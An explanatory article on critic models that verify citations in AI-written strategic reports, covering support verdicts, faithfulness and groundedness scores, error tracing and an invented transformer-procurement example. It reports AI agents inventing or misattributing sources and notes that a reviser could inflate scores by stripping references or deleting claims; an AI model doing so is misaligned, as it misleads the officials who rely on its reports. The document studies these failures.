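# Critic models that check AI-written strategic reports against their sources and revise them

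## AI-written strategic reports and the model that reviews them

A critic model is an AI system that checks a document written by another AI system. Given a research report, the critic opens the cited sources, judges whether they support the statements that cite them, and lists its findings so that a person or another model can correct the text. Such checks are needed because a new kind of software researches and writes long, cited reports by itself.

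### Deep research agents and strategic reports

The systems that write these reports are called deep research agents. *Beyond Single-shot Writing* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines one as a system of one or more large language models, equipped with web search tools, that finds and analyses material on its own and turns it into a comprehensive, cited report. The user types a question and gets back a structured document that links its statements to their sources. OpenAI launched its agent in February 2025, and *Introducing deep research* (OpenAI, 2025) promised that it would synthesise hundreds of online sources in tens of minutes.

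These documents can be long. *Self-prompting and cross-model consensus enable reproducible data extraction from scientific literature* (2026) describes a trial of seven deep research agents on a question about calcium binding. An agent called Edison wrote the longest reports, averaging 10,035 words. Claude Opus 4.8 averaged about 21 references per report, while Mistral 3.5 averaged about four. Asta, a research assistant from the Allen Institute for AI, typically puts about 75 in-text citations into a report of 1,500 to 4,000 words, according to *Unraveling the Ai2 Asta Scholarly Research Assistant Citation System* (2026).

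A strategic report is a long, cited document that draws conclusions about what an organisation should expect or do. OpenAI recommends its agent for this kind of work in *Deep research* (2025), a user guide that suggests prompts for market scans, vendor comparisons and summaries of regulation, and explains how to turn the results into rollout plans and due diligence checklists. A wrong figure matters more in a strategic report than in an encyclopedia article because somebody may spend money on a recommendation based on it.

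The following example is invented. A deep research agent drafts a report for an energy ministry, which contains this passage:

> (a) Delivery times for large power transformers tripled from 2021 to 2025 (source 1). (b) One supplier makes 60% of them (source 2). (c) The ministry should therefore order a two-year reserve.

Source 1 reports a rise from 50 to 120 weeks. Source 2 gives 60% only for the largest units. The draft cites no source for (c).

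Each lettered statement is a claim, a single statement that a reader can judge on its own. Claim (a) overstates its source, since 120 weeks is 2.4 times 50 and a tripling would have meant 150. An official who sizes the reserve by the wait for a replacement would plan for 30 weeks too many. Claim (b) applies a figure for the largest units to a whole class of equipment. Claim (c) has an evidence gap, meaning that the draft offers no sufficient source for it. The draft uses "therefore" to present (c) as following from (a) and (b), but (c) also depends on facts they don't contain, such as how often transformers fail and what a reserve costs. The passage still has some value, because a wait of 120 weeks is more than two years and could give a ministry good reason to want spares.

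### Why a reader cannot check every citation

The official would find every error in the transformer passage by opening the two sources. That is easy for two citations, but checking 75 at five minutes each would take more than six hours, and five minutes is optimistic when the source is itself a long report.

Celik and Al-Hashimi (2026), in *Managing Verification Debt*, call this mismatch between fast writing and slow checking "temporal asymmetry". They also describe a "cognitive gap", meaning that the reader may lack the expertise and attention that checking requires, especially where a report crosses several fields. One short sentence can contain an assumption that takes days to investigate, so the length of a text is a poor guide to the effort of checking it. They use "verification debt" for the checking that somebody still has to do before anyone can rely on the result. An unchecked statement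 creates this debt only once it becomes the basis for a further claim or a decision, as (a) does for (c), and the statement may still be true. The article is a commentary about scientific research and presents no tests of these ideas, but its description fits a ministry well.

Skipping the check can be sensible. Suppose a reader gains $V$ from acting on a sound report, loses $D$ from acting on a faulty one, and gives up $c$ in order to check. Checking beats ignoring the report only if the probability that it is sound is above $c/V$, and beats trusting it unchecked only if that probability is below $1 - c/D$. Once $c/V$ reaches $1 - c/D$, no probability meets both conditions. *AI-Augmented Research* (2026) contains a proof that checking is then never strictly the best option, so readers choose between trusting and ignoring. If $V$ and $D$ are equal, this happens once $c$ reaches half of $V$.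 The economic case for a critic model is that it lowers $c$, though only if readers have grounds to believe its verdicts.

In practice, people seem to take sources largely on trust. In a survey for *GhostCite* (2026), 76.7% of 30 peer reviewers of scientific papers said they do not thoroughly check references, and 80% said they had never suspected a fake one. The sample is small, but these experts are supposed to scrutinize papers, and a busy official is unlikely to do better. Drug researchers interviewed for *Making Sense of Animal-to-Human Drug Development Evidence* (2026) did check AI output. They had found fabricated publications and inaccurate summaries in it, and verifying papers took up some of the time they saved on finding them. One of them stopped using AI for literature searches.

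A reader can also check selectively, starting with the most important citations, as people interviewed for *Rethinking Inline Citation Verification in Scholarly Communication* (2026) proposed. They hoped AI could help with citations that reviewers now overlook for lack of time or expertise, but they were reluctant to rely fully on its judgments. OpenAI advises users to review the underlying sources, especially before making a decision.

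### Two reports that went wrong

In December 2024 Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations commissioned the consulting firm Deloitte to review the Targeted Compliance Framework, a system that automates penalties for people on welfare. The contract was worth about A$440,000, and the department published the 237-page report in July 2025. Chris Rudge, who researches health and welfare law at Sydney University, found up to 20 errors in it. According to an Associated Press story in Newsday (2025), the report cited academic papers that do not exist and quoted words that a federal judge never wrote.

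Correspondence that the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations later released shows that Deloitte had used generative AI to summarise a court case and to complete and format citations. Deloitte confirmed that these tools had probably contributed to the errors. The department complained that nobody had told it about the AI use at the time and demanded the final instalment back, A$97,587.11. CFO Dive confirmed a refund of more than A$97,000, a little over a fifth of the price.

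One citation error raised in the correspondence matters more for the design of a critic than the imaginary books do. Deloitte had cited a real article by the legal scholar Terry Carney, under the wrong title, to support a point about system architecture. According to a journalist's enquiry to the department, the article argues against excessive conditions on welfare. A critic that checked only whether the article exists would have corrected the title and left the misuse in place.

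Deloitte corrected the footnotes and the summary of the court case, and said the corrections did not change its findings or recommendations. That may be true, because the firm had also examined the department's computer code and could have based its recommendations on that work. But if so, the faulty citations had supported nothing important, which is close to Rudge's complaint that the authors had used his colleagues' work as "tokens of legitimacy" without reading it.

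The other case is a study of customer service and "agentic" AI (systems that carry out tasks by themselves), which the consulting firm KPMG published in October 2025. KPMG took the study down from some of its websites in June 2026, after the detection company GPTZero had found false case studies in it and the Financial Times had asked the organisations concerned about them. Swissinfo's *KPMG report contained AI hallucinations on benefits of . . . AI*, a reprint of the newspaper's article, reports that the bank UBS called the passage about its AI agents "factually incorrect" and that Swiss Federal Railways called the one about itself "not accurate". KPMG said that it was investigating and that it expects its staff to validate content and verify sources.

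GPTZero's *Chasing the Hallucinations* goes through all 45 references in the study. Five point accurately to a real source. Another 28 garble one, mostly by paraphrasing its title, and the remaining 12 are too vague to trace. GPTZero sells the tool that flagged them, so it has an interest in a dramatic result, but it published its verdict on each reference. For the 33 references it could match to a source, it also graded whether the source backs the case study:

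| State of the reference | Full support | Partial support | No support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate (5) | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Garbled (28) | 11 | 5 | 12 |

So an accurate reference wasn't evidence that a claim was true. The magazine article cited for UBS exists under exactly the title KPMG gave, but it doesn't describe AI agents. Many of the garbled references led to a source that did support the text. The numbers are small and some of the matches are guesses, but a critic that only checked whether references were real would have passed unsupported claims here and flagged supported ones.

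GPTZero found that the study's claims had meanwhile spread to trade publications, a large Czech newspaper, and answers from ChatGPT and Gemini. A deep research agent that finds one of these repetitions can cite a real source for a false statement.

Other reports have had similar problems. *Deloitte allegedly cited AI-generated research in a million-dollar report* (Paoli, 2025) describes a second Deloitte case, in Canada, and eWeek's *GPTZero Flags Suspected AI Content and False Citations in PwC Reports* covers four publications by PwC Middle East. EY retracted a study over fake footnotes a month before KPMG withdrew its own.

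Invented references may be disappearing. In the calcium-binding trial from *Self-prompting and cross-model consensus enable reproducible data extraction from scientific literature*, five of the seven agents invented none. Real sources that don't support the text are the more persistent problem. Chen and colleagues tested an earlier generation of agents and found that the cited sources supported only about 63% to 83% of the cited claims in first drafts, depending on the agent and the set of questions.

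### Writer, critic, reviser and human reader

Having one person write a report and another check it is an old practice. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal programmes for Congress. Its *The rigorous process for producing fact-based information* (2019) says that staff check "literally every line" of every report. The auditors on the team document the evidence for each fact and analysis in the draft, then an auditor from outside the team must check that the evidence supports them. Without that evidence, the outside auditor could do little more than judge whether the draft sounds right.

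A pipeline of AI models divides the work in much the same way.

| Role | Works from | Passes on |
|---|---|---|
| Writer | The question and the sources it finds | A draft with citations |
| Critic | The draft and the cited sources | Findings, each tied to one claim and to the passage that bears on it |
| Reviser | The draft and the findings | A revised report and a record of the changes |
| Human reader | The revised report and the findings still open | A decision, or a request for more research |

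One model can fill several of these roles. The reviser may be the critic, the writer or a third model. Microsoft's Critique feature is one commercial version of the idea. In Chen and colleagues' notation, an agent $A$ answers a question $q$ with a report $r_1 = A(q)$ and, after feedback $f_1$ from a user, produces a second version $r_2 = A(q, r_1, f_1)$. In a pipeline with a critic, the critic's findings replace $f_1$. The reviser then has no information about the sources beyond what the findings contain, unless it opens the sources itself.

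The form of a finding therefore matters, because a reviser given only "claim (a) seems overstated" has to guess at a better wording. A useful finding on (a) would contain the sentence from the draft, the figures of 50 and 120 weeks from source 1, the verdict that the source supports a rise but not a tripling, and a proposed correction, such as "rose from 50 to 120 weeks". The critic would quote the words that limit the 60% in (b) to the largest units, and the reviser would add that limit. Claim (c) has no source to check, but the critic can report the gap and name the evidence that would fill it, such as failure rates and the price of a reserve. The writer can then search for that evidence.

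If the search finds nothing, (c) reaches the human reader as an open point. Celik and Al-Hashimi propose a "decision gate" for such cases. Before the work moves on, an accountable person makes sure that someone has examined the claims the next step depends on and that any outstanding checks are either done or knowingly waived. For the ministry, the gate comes before the official signs the order for transformers. A good critic leaves fewer points to settle there, and the official remains answerable for the order.

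The critic should close evidence gaps, by getting claims corrected or better sourced, and leave sound conclusions intact. The second aim matters because revision can also make a report worse. When the agents that Chen and colleagues tested revised their reports, they lost or weakened 16% to 28% of the content they had already covered.

Two dangers correspond to these aims. The first is that the critic weakens a conclusion that the evidence supports. For example, it might revise the transformer draft to read "delivery times may have lengthened, and the ministry may wish to consider its options". This isn't false, but source 1 supports saying plainly that the wait more than doubled, and the revision no longer tells the ministry that. The second danger is that the critic rewords claims instead of checking them. A model that never opens source 1 can change "tripled" to "reportedly tripled", which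 sounds more careful but leaves the figure wrong.

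## When a source supports a claim

A source supports a claim when a careful reader of the source would accept the claim as stated. To check "tripled" against the figures of 50 and 120 weeks in source 1, the critic must judge whether such a reader would accept the word, using ordinary language skills and arithmetic but no outside knowledge of transformers.

*Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (2021) turns this idea into a test. The tester puts "according to" and the source's name in front of the claim, then asks whether a generic hearer would affirm the result. The hearer must be able to interpret the claim in its context, so the tester has to settle what "them" means in claim (b). The claim also needs a date, because "delivery times have doubled" can be right one year and wrong the next. The definition lets the tester choose how confident the hearer must be, which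 leaves some room for rounding. A rise of 2.9 times might pass as a tripling, but a rise of 2.4 times shouldn't.

### Existence, topic, truth and partial support

As in the KPMG study, a source can exist without supporting the claim that cites it. In *OpenBioRQ*, Jeong (2026) audited 4,863 citations that AI agents produced while answering open questions in biomedicine. Only 0.7% failed to lead to a paper. Of the rest, 15.9% cited a paper that didn't support the claim, according to one judge model, or 10.6% according to a judge from a different model family. One agent wrote that a vaccine's efficacy had stayed at about 91% against symptomatic COVID-19 and cited a real ophthalmology article that never mentions a vaccine.

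A source that doesn't support a claim is harder to catch when it is on the right topic. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) scored every citation in reports written by 14 models on whether the link worked, whether the page was on topic, and whether it supported the facts cited to it. For the eleven frontier models, 94% to 100% of links worked and 81% to 96% of pages were on topic, but the pages supported the facts only 39% to 77% of the time. A fact scored zero if the page contradicted it, if the page didn't contain it, or if its support was uncertain, so some of the shortfall reflects uncertainty rather than error.

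*CompareDR* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for research reports, describes a typical mismatch. A report on removing alcohol from wine explained a machine called a spinning cone column and gave its operating temperatures, but cited a study of a different process, GoLo, which has no moving parts and runs under other conditions. A reader who skimmed the study might miss the mismatch because it also mentions wine, alcohol and temperatures. Newer models also overstate how closely a source fits. In *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old* (2026), three systems described 18% to 24% of the papers in one lower relevance grade as near matches to the question.

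Whether a claim is true is a separate question from whether its source supports it. The vaccine figure was roughly right, and the agent named the correct trial in its text, but the citation was useless. A source can also support a false claim, as the trade publications that repeated KPMG's false case studies did. Support and truth do tend to go together. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) reports that claims without support in any retrieved page were less factual than claims with it. But *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026) summarises work by van Dort and Heuss (2026), who found that a model's decision to attach a citation is separable from whether the statement came from the cited passage. A neat citation is therefore weak evidence that the source supports the claim or that the claim is true.

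Partial support is the easiest failure to mistake for full support, because the critic finds matching words in the source. *SEVA* (2026), which presents a model that verifies claims against sources, gives an example. The claim is that a study involved 500 participants from 12 countries, but the source describes 500 volunteers from eight nations. The number of participants matches but the number of countries doesn't, so the source doesn't support the claim as stated.

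### The verdicts, and pages that fail to load

Most checking procedures use some version of four verdicts:

| Verdict | What the critic found in the cited source |
|---|---|
| Supported | Passages that would lead a careful reader to accept the whole claim |
| Partial | Passages that back one part of the claim but not the rest |
| Contradicted | A passage that cannot be true together with the claim |
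| Insufficient | No passage that settles the matter, or no access to the source |

Wu and colleagues add the label "not cited" for claims without a reference. Their critic also gives each claim a citation status and a fact status. The citation status depends only on the cited source, but the critic may search further to determine the fact status. For the vaccine claim, the citation status would be "insufficient" and the fact status "supported", so the reviser should replace the reference and leave the sentence unchanged.

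A page that fails to load belongs under "insufficient". A source contradicts a claim only if it contains a statement that conflicts with it, and an error message doesn't. The cause is often the publisher's access restrictions rather than a problem with the claim. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026), a judge model re-examined 6,852 citations and returned "unverifiable" for 2.74% of them. In 23.9% of those verdicts, its reasoning mentioned refused access, such as cookie walls and blocks by publishers' sites. Medical citations in particular led to paywalls.

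A critic that counted failed access to a source against the claim would penalise writers for citing paywalled journals, and a reviser acting on its findings would weaken sound statements. Instructions alone may not prevent this. Wu and colleagues told their judge not to treat failed access as contradiction, but their audit still found cases where it had lowered a score because a source was inaccessible. The critic should also record why access failed. A "not found" error is some reason to suspect an invented address, although pages also move, while a paywall is almost no reason to suspect one.

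In claim (a) of the transformer report, source 1 supports the rise but contradicts the tripling, so the verdict on the whole claim is "partial". *SEVA* has only two labels for a whole claim and would return "not attributable". Recording the verdict on each part matters more than the choice of label, because the reviser uses those verdicts to determine which words to keep.

Source 2 neither supports nor contradicts claim (b), although the claim looks similar. Suppose the largest units make up a share $s$ of all large power transformers. A supplier with 60% of the largest units could have as little as $0.6s$ of the whole class, if it makes no other units, or as much as $0.6s + (1 - s)$, if it makes all the others. With $s = 0.2$, the range is 12% to 92%. The claimed 60% falls within the range whatever $s$ is, so (b) may well be true and the verdict is "insufficient". Some judges would call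 it "partial" because the number and the supplier match, but both labels lead to the same repair.

Claim (c), the recommendation, needs a different kind of check.

### Checking a report step by step

The critic first splits the report into claims. *A Claim Decomposition Benchmark for Long-form Answer Verification* (2024) defines an atomic claim as an indivisible minimal fact about an individual or the relationship between individuals. Such a claim should preserve the original meaning, be verifiable, and make sense without the surrounding text, so the critic rewrites (b) as "one supplier makes 60% of large power transformers". Splitting too finely can change the meaning. If a report predicts a wait of 150 weeks provided that demand keeps growing, dropping the condition creates a claim that the writer never made.

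Some sentences are ambiguous. For example, the 60% in (b) could refer to units or revenue. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (2025) criticises earlier methods for ignoring such ambiguity or assuming that a model can always resolve it. Reporting the ambiguity is safer than making the model pick a reading, because the model may draw on its memory and introduce an error of its own.

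Next the critic matches claims with citations. Onweller and colleagues do this with a program that reads the document's markup, without a language model. The program applies a citation at the end of a passage to every earlier sentence in the passage that has no citation. This fits how models often cite, but it will fail a sentence that the writer never meant the citation to cover. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* also found that many claims in chatbot answers were supported by a different cited page, and some by a page the system had retrieved but never cited. A critic should check those pages before it reports an evidence gap, because the claim may only need a different citation.

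The critic then needs the text of the source. It can fetch the page again, with the access problems described above, or use the copy that the writer retrieved. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026), a study of where citation errors arise, takes raw documents from the log of the original run, which avoids paywalls and pages that have changed. This works only if the log contains the full page.

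The critic extracts the passages that bear on the claim from the text. *ReportBench* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) has a model locate the most relevant passage and compare it with the statement in a separate step, so that a person can inspect both results. Hirsch and colleagues require the model to copy passages word for word. Software rejects any passage that does not appear exactly in the text, and the model may retry up to five times. This check keeps out invented passages, but the model can still misread a real one.

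The next step tests entailment, that is, whether the passages give a reader enough reason to accept the claim. The prompt that Hirsch and colleagues adapted for this step defines full support as covering "most information in the statement". In (a), the equipment, the period and the direction all match source 1 and only the factor is wrong, so a judge following that wording could pass it. Splitting off the number beforehand reduces this risk. *A Comparative Analysis of Faithfulness Metrics and Humans in Citation Evaluation* (2024) compared several automatic measures with human judgments of full, partial and no support, and found that they had limited ability to recognise partial support.

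Finally, the critic records the verdict, the passage and the reason. *SEVA*'s output for the study with 500 participants lists both comparisons and ends with the proposed fix of changing 12 to 8.

### Citation faithfulness and claim groundedness

With a verdict for every claim, a critic can score the whole report. Let $E$ be the set of all claims, $E_{\text{cited}}$ the claims that have at least one citation, and $S$ the claims that their cited sources support. Chen and colleagues define citation faithfulness (FA) and claim groundedness (GR) as

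$$FA = \frac{|S|}{|E_{\text{cited}}|}, \qquad GR = \frac{|S|}{|E|}.$$

Suppose the ministry's report has ten claims, of which eight have citations. The cited sources support five, support one in part and contradict one, and the source for the eighth won't load. Faithfulness is then 5/8, or 62.5%, and groundedness is 5/10, or 50%. Both numbers move when the scorer changes a rule or the reviser changes the text:

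| Change | Faithfulness | Groundedness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5/8 = 62.5% | 5/10 = 50% |
| Give half credit for partial support | 5.5/8 = 68.8% | 5.5/10 = 55% |
| Leave out the claim whose source won't load | 5/7 = 71.4% | 5/9 = 55.6% |
| Strip the citations from the three claims that failed | 5/5 = 100% | 5/10 = 50% |
| Delete those three claims | 5/5 = 100% | 5/7 = 71.4% |

Neither faithfulness nor groundedness is safe as the only target of a revision. A reviser can reach perfect faithfulness by removing references, which makes the report worse. Removing references doesn't raise groundedness, but deleting claims does, including the claim behind the paywall, which may be true and well sourced.

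Groundedness equals faithfulness multiplied by the share of claims that have citations. On one set of questions in the tests by Chen and colleagues, first drafts from OpenAI's agent had a faithfulness of 63.6% and a groundedness of 28.8%, which implies that about 45% of the claims had a citation. Perplexity's agent scored 71.7% and 56.4%, which implies about 79%. Most of the difference between the agents' groundedness scores therefore came from uncited claims. Uncited claims can still be correct. Li and colleagues had web-connected models vote on the uncited statements in reports from OpenAI's agent, and the vote went in favour of 95.8% of them.

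How partial support is scored can change which system looks better. *DeepResearchGym* (2025) gives it half a point. *Understanding DeepResearch via Reports* (Fan, Niu and colleagues, 2025) scores full support as 1, partial support as 0 and no support as −1. OpenAI's agent had full support for 71% of its pairs of claim and source, against 69% for Alibaba's Qwen, but Qwen had the higher average score, 0.55 against 0.49. The average is the share of pairs with full support minus the share with none, so the figures imply that about 22% of OpenAI's pairs had no support, against 14% of Qwen's.

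*DeepTRACE* (2025) also counts pairs rather than claims. Write $C_{ij} = 1$ if statement $i$ cites source $j$, and $F_{ij} = 1$ if source $j$ supports statement $i$. Citation accuracy is then

$$\frac{\sum_{ij} C_{ij}F_{ij}}{\sum_{ij} C_{ij}}.$$

In one worked example, four of a report's seven citations are accurate. "Citation thoroughness" divides those four by all ten pairs of a claim and a source that supports it, so it is low when a report leaves good evidence unused. A metric's name doesn't reliably indicate its formula. *ResearcherBench* (2025), for example, uses "groundedness" for something closer to the share of claims that have a citation.

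A report can also score high for faithfulness when the research behind it is poor. *On-Device Deep Research at 4B* (2026) tested a small model, and one setup scored 0.581 for faithfulness while finding only 39.6% of the papers it should have cited. Many of its claims matched their sources, but it often used the wrong sources.

### How often citations fail

| Study | What it counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
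| Li and colleagues | Cited statements that match their source, July 2025 | 79% for OpenAI's agent, 73% for Gemini's |
| Fan and colleagues | Pairs of claim and source with full support | 55% to 71% for four commercial agents |
| Chen and colleagues | All claims, cited or not, with support in first drafts | 29% to 65% for four agents |
| Onweller and colleagues | Citations whose page supports the facts | 39% to 77% for eleven frontier models |
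| Hirsch and colleagues | Sentences in need of a citation whose citations support them | 7% to 59% for three open-source agents |

Every row gives reason to expect that a substantial share of citations won't fully support their claims. The rows don't show a trend, because they use different questions, judges and units. None of them covers the strongest models of late 2026, which may do better.

More searching can make a report's citations less reliable. When Onweller and colleagues raised the limit on tool calls from two to 150, the share of facts supported by their cited sources fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6, although the links still generally worked and the pages were generally relevant. They suspect that the models mix up facts when they draw on too many pages. This matters because a ministry is likely to commission long reports with many sources.

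### Where the errors enter

An overall score doesn't tell a developer which part of the system to fix. Many deep research agents consist of several models in a chain. A searcher condenses web pages, a researcher writes notes from the results, and an orchestrator assembles the final report. Hirsch and colleagues compare this to a game of telephone, in which facts and citations can get lost at every handover. Their method tests what each model wrote against the text that it received, on the assumption that the text it received was right. For each sentence, a judge model (GPT-5 mini) proceeds as follows:

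1. Copy out all the passages in the input that support the sentence. If together they don't fully support it, the sentence is a hallucination.
2. Identify the citations that belong to each passage and set aside passages without any. If the remaining passages no longer entail the sentence, the error is uncited input reliance.
3. Identify the citations of the sentence itself. If it has none, the error is uncited output.
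4. Keep only the passages whose citations all appear in the sentence, so that $C_{\text{passage}} \subseteq C_{\text{sentence}}$. If these don't entail the sentence, the error is insufficient citations. Otherwise the sentence passes.

All four errors occurred in AI-Q, an agent from Nvidia:

| Error | Example |
|---|---|
| Hallucination | The orchestrator added two points to its account of a Japanese consumer study that its notes didn't contain |
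| Uncited input reliance | The orchestrator repeated a researcher's uncited remark about models for managing investment portfolios |
| Uncited output | The orchestrator paraphrased Berkshire Hathaway's 1992 shareholder letter and dropped the citation that the note had included |
| Insufficient citations | A researcher cited a PwC press release for a $1 billion investment and for its share of fee income, which the release doesn't give |

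In the Japanese example, the orchestrator had apparently added points from its training, but the cited page did discuss some of them. "Hallucination" here describes how the sentence was produced, and a source can still support part of such a sentence.

To trace errors in a finished report, Hirsch and colleagues take each sentence that its cited documents fail to support and run the test on the orchestrator. If the orchestrator passes, they move on to the model that wrote the passage it relied on, and continue until they find an error or reach a raw document. They applied this to 20 questions and to the three agents that led the open-source ranking of a common benchmark in May 2026:

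| System | Citation recall | Errors traced to the orchestrator | Hallucinations among all errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-Q | 58.7% | 84.7% | about 31% |
| MS-Agent | 28.5% | 52.6% | about 11% |
| TrajectoryKit | 7.1% | 100% | 95% |

Citation recall is the measure in their row of the earlier table. TrajectoryKit, which runs on a much smaller model, often invented precise statistics and cited sources that didn't contain them.

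The 84.7% for AI-Q is surprising because its orchestrator made mistakes in only 30.9% of sampled sentences, while its researcher made them in 70.8%. The figure is high partly because many of the researcher's notes never reach the report. The tracing rule probably also raises it, because tracing starts from the end and stops at the first fault, which attributes the error to the orchestrator when both models erred.

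About 70% of the orchestrator's errors concerned citations. Either it had the evidence in its notes but lost the link to it, or it relied on a note that had no link. A critic might respond to the failed citation by weakening the sentence, when restoring the right reference would often be enough.

Extracts from single documents were AI-Q's most reliable material, with mistakes in 3.8% of cases. Hirsch and colleagues therefore removed the researcher's notes and gave the orchestrator the raw snippets of the cited pages. On 50 questions, citation recall rose from 64.5% to 69.7%, and citation precision, the relevance of the citations given, rose from 87.6% to 94.1%. Telling the orchestrator not to use uncited information raised recall just as much and raised precision to 91.0%. Scores for report quality barely changed. The standard errors on recall are about four points, so the five-point gain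 is suggestive at best. The gain in precision is somewhat firmer. The same reasoning favours giving a critic the original passages instead of another model's summary of them.

### How far to trust an automatic verdict

Hirsch and colleagues also tested the judge itself. Graduate students labelled 50 sentences from AI-Q, two to a sentence, with a third settling disagreements. They chose among six labels: the four errors, "no issues" and "no citation needed". The judge gave the same label as the humans in 76% of cases. Cohen's kappa corrects such a figure for agreement by chance:

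$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. The reported $\kappa$ of 0.62 implies a $p_e$ of about 0.37. The two human annotators reached 0.71 with each other before the third joined, so people also find these cases hard.

At 76% agreement, a human panel would change about 18 verdicts on a report with 75 citations. Some of those changes would only swap one type of error for another, which matters less. The 76% comes from a small sample of 50 sentences from one system, so the true rate could plausibly lie anywhere from 63% to 86%. Wu and colleagues found a similar weakness with a different method. When their evaluator compared pairs of reports, its agreement with a human reviewer was lowest on evidence, at 58.75%.

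Even an accurate critic would raise many false alarms on a good draft. Suppose it catches 90% of unsupported claims and wrongly flags 10% of supported ones. In a draft with 100 claims, 80 of them supported, it flags 18 claims correctly and 8 wrongly. If 95 are supported, it flags 4 or 5 correctly and 9 or 10 wrongly, so about two thirds of its findings are mistaken. A reviser that applied them all would damage more claims than it repaired. A person or another model should therefore check each finding against the quoted passage before the reviser changes the text.

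### Supported by the evidence, and false

A critic can also apply the definition of support correctly and still approve a false claim if its evidence is incomplete. *Who Verifies the Tools?* (Jeffries, 2026) studies a research assistant that searches 17,807 historical documents for the Pilsudski Institute in New York. The archive held 4,772 matching documents from 1920, but the search tool fetched at most 20 and printed "Found 20 document(s)". An agent that reads this line may tell the user that the archive holds 20 documents from 1920, and a verifier that compares the answer with the line will find that they match.

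Jeffries tested three verifier models on 30 false answers about how much text a tool had searched, how many results existed, or whether a page number was an estimate. Each model judged each answer against two descriptions of the same search results, one that omitted their limits and one that stated them. The models accepted the false answer in all 90 verdicts with the incomplete description and rejected it in all 90 with the complete one. Clearer wording helped much less where an agent had confused two kinds of identifier, a mistake that in real use had produced a valid link to an unrelated item. Jeffries concludes that software should enforce the distinction between the identifiers.

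A further test used 46 false answers that agents had actually written, with two verdicts on each. It varied both the evidence and the question. An answer counted as supported if its statements had a factual basis. To be correct, it also had to be free of conflict with any other relevant information available. The verifiers accepted the false answers this often:

| Question | Tool output only | Tool output and the missing facts |
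|---|---|---|
| Is the answer supported? | 88 of 92 | 56 of 92 |
| Is the answer correct? | 90 of 92 | 0 of 92 |

Acceptance of the wrong claims fell to zero only when the verifiers had the missing facts and were asked to judge correctness. Asking about correctness alone made no difference, because the verifiers had no facts that could expose the error. Supplying the facts alone helped only partly. A verifier asked only whether the tool output supports a claim may reasonably ignore anything else. Jeffries picked the cases from known defects in one system, so the numbers don't show how common the problem is. The verifiers were also given the missing facts, which a critic in real use would have to find.

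A critic therefore needs more than the text the writer worked from. It should have the full source and, for any claim about a total or an absence, such as "no utility publishes failure rates", a record of what the search covered and where it stopped. It should judge support and correctness separately, as Wu and colleagues' two statuses allow. Suppose the ministry's agent had read only the first page of source 1, and a later page limited the 120 weeks to orders from one country. A critic given the same first page would accept "rose from 50 to 120 weeks" as a correction to (a), and the official would still be planning with the wrong number.

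## Conclusions that no single source states

A critic can check claim (a) by comparing its figures with those in source 1. It can't do the same for claim (c), the recommendation that the ministry order a two-year reserve of transformers, because that also depends on failure rates and costs that neither source gives. A recommendation combines facts from several sources with assumptions about the organisation that will act on it, so even a well-researched one won't appear in any single source.

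Explanations and forecasts can also go beyond what any single source states. Suppose one article reports that demand for electricity is rising and another that transformers are taking longer to arrive. Neither article establishes that demand caused the delays, which could also come from a shortage of steel. A reviser that deleted such conclusions would raise the report's groundedness, but it would also remove the advice the ministry paid for.

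### Four kinds of statement

| Kind | Example | What counts as checking it |
|---|---|---|
| Reported fact | Waits rose from 50 to 120 weeks | Finding the passage that states it |
| Inference | The ministry could not replace a failed unit within two years | Checking every premise, then looking for a way the premises could hold and the conclusion fail |
| Forecast | Waits will still exceed 100 weeks in 2028 | Checking the data and the assumed trend, and comparing similar past forecasts with what happened |
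| Recommendation | The ministry should order a two-year reserve | Checking the facts and forecasts it uses, comparing alternatives, and stating whose goals and costs it assumes |

A small change in wording can turn a reported fact into a forecast. "An industry analyst expects waits above 100 weeks in 2028" is a fact about the analyst, and the analyst's page supports it. Without the attribution, the sentence becomes the report's own forecast, and the page supports it only as one person's opinion. A critic that just matches sentences with pages would mark both versions as supported.

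Causal explanations are inferences, and a critic tests them by looking for other possible causes. For example, if waiting times grew just as much in countries where demand was flat, rising demand is probably not the main cause. Forecasts are harder to test because the outcome is known only after the decision has been made. Even then, a single outcome is weak evidence of whether a forecaster was right to give a probability of 70%.

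Recommendations also contain a judgment about goals. Whether the ministry should pay to avoid a rare blackout depends partly on how much risk it is willing to accept, which no source can settle. The critic can still make the recommendation's assumption about acceptable risk explicit, so that the official can reject it.

### The premises behind the transformer recommendation

Claim (c) doesn't define a "two-year reserve". Suppose it means enough spares to replace the units that fail in two years. The argument for it then needs at least these premises:

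| Premise | Source that bears on it | State after checking |
|---|---|---|
| A replacement takes 120 weeks to arrive | Source 1 | Supported, once the reviser corrects "tripled" |
| The wait will still be long when the reserve arrives | Source 1, which covers only 2021 to 2025 | A forecast without a source |
| Other suppliers could not deliver sooner | Source 2, for the largest units only | Open |
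| Units fail often enough to use up the spares | None | Unstated |
| Waiting for a replacement costs more than keeping a spare | None | Unstated |
| A spare fits wherever a unit fails | None | Unstated |

The cost of waiting matters most here, because a long wait is harmless if the grid can manage without the missing unit. Let $p$ be the probability that the ministry will need a particular spare, $L$ the loss for each week without a working unit, $T$ the number of weeks of waiting that the spare saves, and $K$ the cost of buying and keeping it. On average the spare pays for itself if

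$$pLT > K, \qquad \text{or equivalently} \qquad L > \frac{K}{pT}.$$

With invented values of $p = 0.25$ and $K$ = €5 million, the break-even loss depends on the wait as follows:

| Wait for a replacement | Weekly loss above which a spare pays |
|---|---|
| 150 weeks (the draft's tripling) | €133,000 |
| 120 weeks (source 1, 2025) | €167,000 |
| 50 weeks (source 1, 2021) | €400,000 |

The correction to (a) therefore changes whether the spare is worth buying in some cases but not others. If a missing transformer costs €150,000 a week, the spare is worth buying on the draft's figure but not on the correct one. It is worth buying on either figure if the cost is €1 million a week. The correction also affects the size of the reserve. The proposed two years, or 104 weeks, is 16 weeks shorter than the true wait, but 46 weeks shorter than the wait in the draft.

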